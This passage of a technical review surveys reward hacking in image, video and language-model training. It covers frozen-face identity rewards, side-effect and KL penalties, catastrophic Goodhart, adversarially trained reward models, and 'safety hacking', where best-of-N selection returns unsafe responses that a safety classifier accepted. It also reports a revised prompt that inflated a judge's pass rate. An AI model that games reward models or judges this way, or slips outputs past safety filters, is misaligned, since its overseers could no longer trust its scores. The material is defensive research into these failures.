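| Original model | 0.578 | 7% |
| Reward without KL regularization | 0.754 | 58% |
| Reward without the pool of real faces | 0.739 | 52% |
| Reward with both safeguards | 0.694 | 10% |

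The two versions with the highest similarity also had the most frozen faces. Neither safeguard was enough alone. The original model's 7% can't be due to the reward, so it gives a rough idea of how often the judge flags ordinary stiffness. With 600 test scenes, the difference between 7% and 10% could be chance.

A stronger KL penalty also reduced over-optimization. When the penalty had the same weight as the reward, 52% of videos were over-optimized, compared with 10% when it had ten times the reward's weight. A further tenfold increase lowered the rate only to 9%, while face similarity fell to 0.637, leaving about half the improvement over the original model.

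A short calculation suggests why the pool of real faces isn't enough. Let $u_1,\dots,u_F$ be the embeddings of the real faces, scaled to length one, with average $m$, and let $g$ be the embedding of a generated face, also of length one. The reward for that frame is

$$\frac1F\sum_{j=1}^F\langle g,u_j\rangle=\langle g,m\rangle$$

This is largest when $g$ points in the same direction as $m$, and that direction is the same for every frame. The pool therefore removes the special advantage of the input photograph's expression, but a video whose face embedding never changes still gets the highest score. The KL penalty helps preserve the movement the original model had learned.

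In a study with 96 volunteers, the full method beat the original model on identity and did about equally well on motion and visual quality. Shen and colleagues also measured similarity with a second face recognition network, and it rose by about the same amount, from 0.581 to 0.699. This makes it unlikely that training only exploited a quirk of ArcFace, although a frozen face would also pass this check.

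Frozen faces are mainly a case of copying, since a frozen face still belongs to the right person. But an error in the metric adds to the incentive to freeze them. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) reports that face embeddings give higher similarity when two photographs share the same pose or gaze, so some of the measured difference comes from pose rather than identity. A perfect measure of identity would give a person's smiling and neutral faces the same score, so freezing the face would bring no advantage.

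### Measuring how much a model copies

In *WithAnyone*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied generators that place a given person in a new scene. In their single-person test set, two real photographs of the same person had an average face similarity of 0.521. Several generators produced images whose similarity to the reference photograph exceeded 0.7, closer than another real photograph of the person would typically be. Earlier research had mostly reported similarity to the reference, which gives the best score to a generator that pastes in the reference face.

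To detect copying, one needs a second real photograph, the target, which shows the person as the prompt describes. *FlashFace* (2024) subtracted similarity to the target from similarity to the reference. Xu and colleagues use angles between embeddings instead. With $g$ for the generated face, $t$ for the target and $r$ for the reference, their copy-paste score is

$$M_{\text{CP}}=\frac{\theta_{gt}-\theta_{gr}}{\theta_{tr}}$$

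where $\theta_{ab}$ is the angle between embeddings $a$ and $b$. (They also set a tiny minimum for the denominator.) The score is 1 if the output's embedding matches the reference, −1 if it matches the target, and 0 if it is equally far from both.

| Generator | Similarity to target | Similarity to reference | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 0.464 | 0.734 | 0.337 |
| UMO | 0.458 | 0.732 | 0.359 |
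| WithAnyone | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.144 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.099 |

For InstantID, the average similarities correspond to angles of about 62° to the target and 43° to the reference, and the two real photographs are about 59° apart. The score is (62 − 43)/59, or roughly a third. The first three generators are nearly equal in similarity to the target, but WithAnyone copies much less than the other two.

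UMO had the highest copy-paste score of the 15 generators compared. *UMO* (2025) describes training with a reward for matching faces, and its two pretrained baselines scored only 0.141 and 0.142. This fits the pattern in video, but UMO's similarity to the target was also higher than the baselines', so part of the gain was a real improvement in likeness.

A low copy-paste score does not show that a picture resembles the right person, because a picture of a stranger would be about equally far from both photographs and also score near zero. Xu and colleagues therefore rank generators on copying only if they reach a minimum similarity to the target. In *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026), a basic version of the generator scored 0.002 on pictures of three or four people, but its similarity to the target was only 0.160.

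Yuan also shows that a face-similarity objective doesn't always lead to copying. Many generators learn by reconstructing a photograph from a face cut out of that same photograph, and pasting the face back in solves this task perfectly. A version trained this way had a copy-paste score of 0.518. Using other photographs of the same person as references, and degrading them, lowered the score to 0.071 but also lowered similarity to the target from 0.494 to 0.215. Adding a loss for ArcFace similarity raised similarity to 0.424 and the copy-paste score to 0.186, still far below the score under plain reconstruction.

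Other measures use several reference photographs instead of one. Meta-LoRA's R-FaceSim leaves out the photograph the generator used and averages similarity over other real photographs of the person. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) compares the output with an anchor built from a set of photographs. Both reduce the benefit of reproducing one pose, but neither penalizes a generator that gives the person the same typical face in every scene.

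### A critic that notices small changes

Some preservation errors are hard for a critic to see, such as a changed marking on an animal that the instruction never mentioned. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreserveReward*, trained a vision-language model to catch them. It reads the instruction, compares the two pictures, explains its reasoning and gives a preservation score from 0 to 25. With $p(s)$ for the probability it assigns to score $s$, and $y$ for the reference score, the main training loss is

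$$\sum_{s=0}^{25}p(s)\left(\frac{s-y}{25}\right)^2$$

This teaches the model what score to give, but not where to look in the pictures. Li and colleagues therefore added two teachers, which are copies of the model given extra input. One gets matching close-ups from both pictures, and the other gets the close-ups and the full pictures. The model learns to reproduce their predictions from the full pictures alone. Because the teachers can be wrong, the training corrects their scores toward the reference scores and skips their guidance when it conflicts with the main loss.

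The 27-billion-parameter version of PreserveReward agreed with people on 84.7% of pairs when judging which of two edits preserved more of the original image. FIRM's critic agreed on 53.7%, and GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the general-purpose models, on 82.7%. PreserveReward scored 84.6% and 80.7% on two other benchmarks, which Li and colleagues treat as unlike the training data. Training a smaller version with the main loss alone raised its accuracy from 39.8% to 67.3%, and the full method raised it to 80.6%.

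FIRM's result may understate how well it evaluates edits. If a critic gives both edits the same score when people preferred one, the test counts that as an error, which is how a model can fall below 50%. Ties are more likely on FIRM's five-point scale than on a scale with 26 values.

Li and colleagues then used several critics as rewards for training the editor Qwen-Image-2.1. Training with PreserveReward raised the editor's scores on three benchmarks of unintended changes, from 8.86 to 8.99 (out of 10), from 8.83 to 9.02 (out of 10), and from 3.67 to 4.07 (out of 5). Training with FIRM's critic lowered all three.

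These benchmark scores measure only preservation, so an editor that returned its input unchanged would score extremely well. Li and colleagues show examples in which the retrained editor carried out the instruction, but they give no instruction-following scores after training. PreserveReward reduces the risk that small unwanted changes go unpenalized. It could replace $C$ in FIRM's product formula, where a separate execution score would keep the editor from earning a high reward by copying its input, but Li and colleagues did not test that combination.

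## 2018 to 2026: Distance penalties and learned rewards in AI alignment

An image editor has to keep its output close to the original photograph because nobody can list everything the edit should leave unchanged. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has the same problem and often uses the same solution. Researchers pick something they consider safe, such as the world as it would be without the system or the behavior of an earlier model, and penalize distance from it. The distance measure then has to stay accurate when a system is optimized against it, as LPIPS had to.

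### Side-effect penalties

A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, even if its reward never mentions vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has brought about, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In small grid worlds, the agent's behavior depended on both the baseline and the distance.

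An agent penalized for changes from the starting state took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. The next baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step.

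The simplest distance they tested measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. In one grid world, the agent has to push a box out of its way and can't fully undo the move in either direction. Under this distance, it took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner for good. Relative reachability instead counts what the agent can no longer reach:

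$$d(s;s')=\frac1N\sum_{z}\max\{0,\;R(s';z)-R(s;z)\}$$

The sum runs over all $N$ possible states $z$, and $R(s;z)$, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $z$. A box in a corner rules out more states than a box away from the walls, so the agent took the slightly longer route.

Averaging over every state is impossible in a large world. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. With one such extra goal, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

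$$r(s,a)-\lambda\,\big|Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the future reward the agent could collect under the extra goal after action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The extra goal was the output of a neural network, trained only on random exploration, that compresses the agent's view of the world into one number.

They tested the agent in SafeLife, a game built on patterns of living cells. The agent earned reward for tasks such as removing red cells. Disturbing green cells did not affect the reward and counted as a side effect. The agent with the learned goal caused between 28% and about 75% as many side effects as an agent trained without a penalty, depending on the task. Penalizing a plain count of changed cells prevented more side effects in two of the tasks but reduced the reward earned. Where new cells appeared at random,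 however, the agent penalized by that count wandered and usually earned nothing, while the agent with the learned goal earned 11% more than the unpenalized one and caused 39% as many side effects.

Surprisingly, one number was enough, even though a network that compresses a whole scene into one number must discard almost everything in it. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers what an agent can achieve under most goals, so the damage shows up under almost any goal. The test was also fairly easy because the game did not reward the agent for destroying green cells. The penalty only had to prevent careless damage, whereas attack A1 rewarded the optimizer for moving away from the original. When the researchers made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving, much as the image editors in the previous section stopped editing.

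### The KL penalty

Language models usually train with a different distance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A language model $\pi$ then trains to produce responses $y$ with a high predicted reward $U$, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[U]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),\qquad D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

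KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Engineers can estimate it directly from the two models' probabilities, so it involves no trained similarity metric that an optimizer could exploit. Its weakness is that it does not account for the content of the responses.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small KL divergence limits errors only under extra assumptions, because a policy that exploits the reward model may be close to the base model. Suppose that one in a thousand of the base model's responses exploits an error in the reward model. Raising that share to half requires a KL of only 2.8 nats. Picking the best of $n$ samples gives a KL of at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats, which is also 2.8 for $n=42$.

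Limiting the size of a prompt edit gives even less protection, since a few words can greatly change behavior. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on a judge's check of the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary but identified defects no more precisely than before.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely. They split the measured reward into real value and error, $U=V+X$. Whether the penalty works depends on how often the base model's responses have very large errors. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$, and light-tailed otherwise.

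For example, an error might exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed). In each case, a new policy copies the base model, except that a fraction $10/t$ of its responses have an error above $t$. This raises its average error, and therefore its measured reward, by at least 10. The last two columns show the resulting KL divergence from the base model.

| $t$ | Share of responses with an error above $t$ | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
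|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain with a smaller and smaller KL. If the share is $1/\sqrt t$ instead, measured reward rises without limit, by at least about $\sqrt t$, while the KL still shrinks to zero. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if real value $V$ is light-tailed, its average returns to the base model's level as the KL goes to zero. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it.

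If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, and real value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of real value. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it does not seem to hold in practice. Their negative result proves only that terrible policies exist near the base model, not that training finds them.

They then looked at the tails of the score distributions from two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores were roughly bell-shaped, which suggests light tails. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The smaller model also looked light-tailed.

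Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences with a high reward from the larger model. The best sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The same KL divergence would allow always choosing from the top one in 600,000 of the chat model's own responses. This is reassuring about these two models, but a better search might find a larger reward, and the tails of $U$ are only indirect evidence about the tails of $X$.

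Bounding the reward also prevents unlimited gains. A reward based on cosine similarity is bounded, for example, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. It can still be high for images that aren't similar, as when ordinary CLIP gave images of noise a similarity of 0.99 to a photograph.

### Correlated proxies

The heavy-tailed example works because KL charges so little for turning an extremely rare response into a merely rare one. Chi-squared divergence charges far more:

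$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

In the second row of the table, where the heavy-tailed KL is 0.15, $\chi^2$ is about 100,000. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that no policy can raise the average error by more than $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the error's standard deviation under the base model. A small $\chi^2$ therefore rules out a large increase in the average error, unless the tail is so heavy that $\sigma$ is infinite.

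*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this divergence to compare how often a policy and a trusted reference policy reach each situation and take each action there. It assumes that the measured reward, or proxy, has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. Optimizing the proxy can still lower the true reward, because the correlation may not hold in situations the reference policy seldom reaches. In the experiments, penalizing changes in the situations reached gave a higher true reward than penalizing changes in action probabilities, and $\chi^2$ often did better than KL.

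Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prepare for the worst reward that fits the correlation. Scale the proxy $P$ and the true reward $R$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Every $R$ with the right correlation then has the form

$$R=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is uncorrelated with $P$ and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $L$ be the ratio between how often the new policy and the reference policy reach a situation and take a given action. The new policy's average of $Z$ equals the reference policy's average of $(L-1)Z$. The worst $Z$ points directly against the part of $L-1$ that $P$ can't explain, and that part has size $\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[P]^2}$. The new policy's improvement over the reference policy is therefore at least

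$$r\,\mathbb E_\pi[P]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[P]^2}$$

Liu and colleagues train the policy to maximize this quantity. If a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation, its $\chi^2$ must be at least 1. With $r=0.9$, the guarantee for that policy is positive as long as $\chi^2$ is below about 5.3. With $r=0.4$, the value they chose for a language model experiment, $\chi^2$ has to stay below about 1.2, so almost every change in behavior must directly raise the proxy.

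They tested the method on simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and tomato watering, and on RLHF. It had a better worst-case reward than the earlier $\chi^2$ method and a competitive true reward. Since the method optimizes the worst case, a second test is more informative. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, and the new policies had higher average rewards and lower variance over a wide range of correlations.

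The guarantee holds only if the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does. It also depends on $L$, which nobody can calculate exactly in a large environment. Both methods estimate it with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behavior apart, so the distance is itself learned. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained its discriminator too little, and that its policy still entered regions the reference policy rarely visited. More training reduced this considerably. In the pandemic and blood sugar simulations, however, the discriminator detected no unfamiliar behavior under any policy, and Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed rare cases.

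### InfoRM: distance inside the reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance inside the reward model. The model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector $s$ and calculates the reward from it. Training pushes $s$ to keep the information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest.

They ran responses from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning through InfoRM, and computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the resulting vectors. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response from these ordinary ones is

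$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

If the components of $s$ are uncorrelated, this amounts to measuring each one in standard deviations. A shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in a component whose standard deviation across ordinary responses is 1, and as 5 in one whose standard deviation is 0.1. The language model trains to maximize $r(x)-\gamma D_M(s)$, where $r(x)$ is InfoRM's reward for response $x$ and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty.

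The idea for the penalty came from a pattern in training without it. GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked if they showed known symptoms, such as excessive caution, missing the point, padding, or repetition. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses were much farther from the ordinary ones than normal responses were. Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate hacked from normal responses on the model and dataset used to compare distances. In the internal space of a standard reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking either.

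Miao and colleagues compared the latent penalty with a KL penalty and with no penalty, using InfoRM's reward each time. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders. Each cell gives the latent penalty's share of wins, then its opponent's. The rest were ties.

| Language model | Helpfulness, against KL | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against KL | Harmlessness, against no penalty |
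|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0% / 13.0% | 28.2% / 24.2% | 30.0% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4% / 16.8% | 25.8% / 20.8% | 32.0% / 26.0% | 43.6% / 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7% / 15.9% | 31.5% / 19.4% | 33.3% / 27.2% | 42.0% / 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2% / 17.0% | 31.5% / 28.1% | 31.6% / 27.5% | 34.8% / 19.6% |

The latent penalty beat KL everywhere. On helpfulness prompts, its lead over KL was large but it was only slightly better than no penalty, so most of its gain over KL came from constraining the model less. A weaker KL penalty might have closed much of that gap. On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still allowed some reward hacking, adding a penalty clearly helped, and KL did nearly as well as the latent distance.

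### When the optimizer also minimizes the distance

Hacked responses stood out as outliers when the language model was trained without a penalty for distance. Adding the penalty makes training favor responses that have both a high reward and an ordinary-looking vector, including any hacked responses that meet both conditions.

Apart from some random noise in the encoding, InfoRM's reward and penalty both depend on a response only through its vector $s$. A bad response with the same vector as a good, ordinary one therefore gets the same reward and penalty, and changing $\gamma$ cannot separate them. Such responses are likely to exist because InfoRM is designed to discard most of the information in the text. The nonsense text that COMET scored above real translations shows how bad they can be.

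Miao and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the share of responses whose distance is so large that at most 1% of ordinary responses would be expected to reach it. This share stayed low during training with the penalty. But the penalty pushes down the same distance, so the share would probably have stayed low even if hacking had moved into the region of ordinary responses. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence because they don't use the latent space. GPT-4 rated quality as stable throughout training and found fewer hacked responses, although it checked only for known symptoms.

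So the penalty remained effective under ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the language model can only learn from responses it already has some chance of producing. The main experiments did not include a deliberate adversary. A test modeled on attack A1 would train a language model to write obviously bad responses while keeping $D_M$ at a normal level.

### Adversarially trained reward models

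Another approach is to repair the reward model, as R-LPIPS tried to do for LPIPS. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find the reward model's errors. They rewarded it for responses that the target reward model rated above average and a second reward model rated very low. They used this disagreement, instead of human labels, as a sign that a response was bad.

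The attack worked on three leading reward models. In pairs where the reward model scored the adversarial response higher, human judges preferred the other response in 100% of cases for the 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for the 70-billion model and 79% for the 340-billion model. The smallest model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation.

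Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to a reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary response labeled as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a standard one. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

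These runs were still short, since standard training on the same kind of data had peaked after about 80 steps. In a simulated setting where the researchers knew the true reward, the best result improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that performance held up for longer. The method also can't detect an error that both reward models share, because both would give the output a high score. One attack failed in two rounds, but other attacks might still succeed.

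In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how well protection against one attack carries over to others. They edited responses that people had rejected to try to make the reward model score them above the preferred response. The search ran for up to 512 steps and tried 256 variants at each. A sentence-insertion attack succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence to a good response raised its score. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

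| Reward model trained against | Typos and word shuffling | Gradient-guided token swaps | Natural-looking word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against inserted sentences nearly eliminated that problem but did little against gradient-guided swaps. Even after the combined training, natural-looking word swaps succeeded almost as often as before, though they took 83 steps on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues argue that the number of steps matters more than the success rate under such a large budget, and that smaller budgets make a model look more robust than it is.

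The robust reward models nevertheless helped in RLHF. Language models trained on them drifted less from the base model, and an AI judge preferred their responses to those from standard training by 46.3% to 42.6% with a weak KL penalty and by 46.1% to 39.9% with a stronger one. The most heavily hardened reward model fitted ordinary human preferences slightly worse than the standard one but produced a better language model. As with image metrics, accuracy on ordinary examples did not reliably predict performance under optimization.

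*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model adversarially so that it avoids overestimating responses. The paper identifies instability as the main challenge, because the language model has to optimize a different reward each time the reward model changes.

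## 2026: What can be proved about optimizing under a learned constraint

A developer can train a model to recognize unsafe outputs and let the optimizer choose only among the outputs it accepts, instead of penalizing distance. The model will accept some unsafe outputs by mistake, and the optimizer may pick one of them. Researchers had seen this happen with image and text metrics for years. In 2026, two groups proved theorems about when it happens, and one group also found a way to certify that it happens rarely.

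### Safe RLHF and its cost model

The best-known learned constraint for language models comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labeled each response safe or unsafe. A reward model $R$ learned the helpfulness rankings. A cost model $C$ learned the rest, by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

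Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of a pair, $y_l$ the less harmful one, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labeled unsafe and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term ranks the two responses, and the other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. The language model $\pi$ should then solve

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[R(y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y)\le 0\ \text{ for every response } y$$

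Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on every response, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, requiring $\mathbb E_\pi[C(y)]+d\le 0$, where $d$ sets the strictness. They enforced this with a penalty whose weight adjusts during training. Human evaluators found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful than the original model. But a model can meet the limit on average while some of its responses exceed it. With $d=0$, a model whose responses have $C(y)=-1$ nine times out of ten and $C(y)=+8$ the tenth time has an average cost of $-0.1$, which satisfies the constraint.

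In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) report that the cost model also makes mistakes because it reacts to keywords. It gave a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" a cost of 0.70, well above zero, where responses count as unsafe. They warn that harmful responses without such words can pass. They also attribute mistakes to the ranking term, because $k$ responses to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels. The comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero just because another response is safer.

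*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes how a learned cost model can make a policy look safer than it is. When a robot hits something, it is more likely to hit something else soon after, so the total cost of an episode has a heavy tail. Cost models trained on rankings tend to spread their scores symmetrically, so they can rank every episode correctly and still underestimate the average cost, which is what the constraint limits. To address this, Li and colleagues train the model to score unsafe episodes above a positive level instead of just above zero.

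Several researchers have tried to prove guarantees for this setup. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable penalty with a fixed one, $\lambda\max(0,\text{excess cost})$. A policy that breaks the limit can gain at most the full range of the reward over the best policy that obeys it. If it still scores higher after the penalty, its excess cost is at most that range divided by $\lambda$.

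Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and rank its candidate responses by $R-\lambda C$, where $R$ is the reward and $C$ is a learned cost. They choose $\lambda$ using a small set of prompts so that the average of $C$ stays within a budget. The bound applies only to this average, so it still holds if $C$ gives a harmful response a low score.

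### When the best accepted response is unsafe

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study the true safety of responses chosen by a common procedure. The procedure draws $N$ responses to a prompt, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward.

Let $\hat g(y)$, between 0 and 1, be the safety model's score for response $y$, and let $b$ be the threshold. The accepted set contains every response with $\hat g(y)\ge b$. It splits into $A$, the responses that are actually safe, and $B$, the unsafe ones. Safety hacking means returning a response from $B$.

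What decides the outcome is how the two parts compare at high rewards. For a reward level $t$, let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single draw lands in $A$ with a learned reward above $t$, and $\Psi_B(t)$ the same for $B$. An unsafe response certainly wins if at least one draw from $B$ exceeds $t$ and no draw from $A$ does. The probability of that event gives a lower bound:

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe pick}]\;\ge\;(1-\Psi_A(t))^N-(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t))^N$$

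Conversely, an unsafe response can't win if some draw from $A$ exceeds a level $s$ and no draw from $B$ does, so

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe pick}]\;\le\;1-(1-\Psi_B(s))^N+(1-\Psi_A(s)-\Psi_B(s))^N$$

Both hold for every choice of $t$ and $s$, so one can pick the levels that give the tightest bounds.

Suppose that 1% of all draws are accepted, unsafe, and have a higher reward than any safe response can get. Setting $t$ at the highest safe reward makes $\Psi_A(t)=0$ and $\Psi_B(t)=0.01$, so the lower bound becomes $1-0.99^N$. The chance of an unsafe pick is at least 63% with 100 draws and at least 99% with 500. Even if one draw in a thousand is a safe response above $t$, the chance is still at least 70% with 300 draws.

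Wachi and colleagues also prove that the chance of an unsafe pick approaches 100% as $N$ grows if the level $t$ can be raised with $N$ so that the expected number of safe draws above it, $N\Psi_A$, goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe draws above it, $N\Psi_B$, grows without limit. This happens, for instance, when the true rewards lie in a bounded range and the reward model's errors are roughly normal but more spread out on $B$ than on $A$. The largest of $N$ normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the highest-scoring draw eventually comes from the group with the larger $\sigma$, however rare that group is.

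A simulation shows how fast this can happen. Of all draws, 39% were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and 60% were rejected. The safe responses had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe responses and 1.0 on the unsafe ones. With one draw, 2.3% of the returned responses were unsafe. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. When the errors had the same spread in both groups, unsafe responses were no longer returned by $N=32$. More draws are therefore harmful only if wrongly accepted responses have a better chance of a very high score than safe ones.

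### Why a small average error doesn't help

Wachi and colleagues use a small example to show that no level of average accuracy in the safety model is enough to guarantee safety. A language model has two possible responses. The safe one appears with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and both learned models score it without error. The unsafe one appears with probability $\varepsilon$. The safety model gives it exactly the threshold score $b$, so it passes, and the reward model overrates it by $\xi$, which puts it just ahead of the safe one.

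The safety model's root-mean-square error is then $b\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the reward model's is $\xi\sqrt\varepsilon$, so both go to zero with $\varepsilon$. But the procedure returns the unsafe response whenever it appears among the draws, which has probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000 and $b=0.95$, the safety model's error is below 0.01, yet 30,000 draws give a 95% chance of returning the unsafe response. If the error is ten times rarer, reaching the same probability takes ten times as many draws. The size of $\xi$ makes no difference, because the procedure uses only the reward model's ranking.

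### Limiting how far the optimizer can concentrate

Average accuracy does control $\kappa$, the unsafe share of the accepted responses. If $q$ is the share of all draws that the safety model accepts and $e$ is its root-mean-square error, then $\kappa\le e^2/(b^2q)$. In the simulation, this bound was 4.1% and the actual share was 2.5%. A procedure that returned a random accepted response would return an unsafe one with probability $\kappa$. The additional risk comes from selecting on reward, so Wachi and colleagues limit that selection.

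They measure it by the $\chi^2$ divergence (stricter than KL about rare responses) between the responses a procedure returns and the accepted responses in general. For any procedure that returns only accepted responses,

$$\big|\Pr[\text{unsafe pick}]-\kappa\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

The number of draws doesn't appear in this bound. Picking the single best response has a $\chi^2$ that grows with the search, so its bound weakens. For the best of $n$ accepted responses with no ties, $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, or about 49 for $n=100$. At $\kappa=2.5\%$, the bound then exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

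To keep $\chi^2$ low, Wachi and colleagues clip the rewards to a fixed range and choose among the accepted responses at random, with probabilities that rise with the reward. A parameter $\beta$ controls how steeply they rise, and $\chi^2$ can't exceed the width of the reward range divided by $\beta$. In the simulation, with a range of 4 and $\beta=1$, the theorem's upper bound on the rate of unsafe picks is 34% at any $N$, and the observed rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. With $\beta=0.02$, which is close to always picking the highest-reward response, the observed rate reached 15% at 8,192 draws.

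The cap does not change $\kappa$. It does not separate unsafe accepted responses from safe ones, so even a procedure that ignores reward returns unsafe responses at the rate $\kappa$. Only a better safety model or a person checking the outputs can lower that rate.

### Safety hacking in language models

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 prompts from three benchmarks of harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the responses, and Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF, ranked them. A different classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, determined which responses counted as unsafe.

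The last two columns split the unsafe picks into those where no safe response passed the filter and those where an unsafe response outscored every safe one. Some rows differ slightly from their totals because of rounding.

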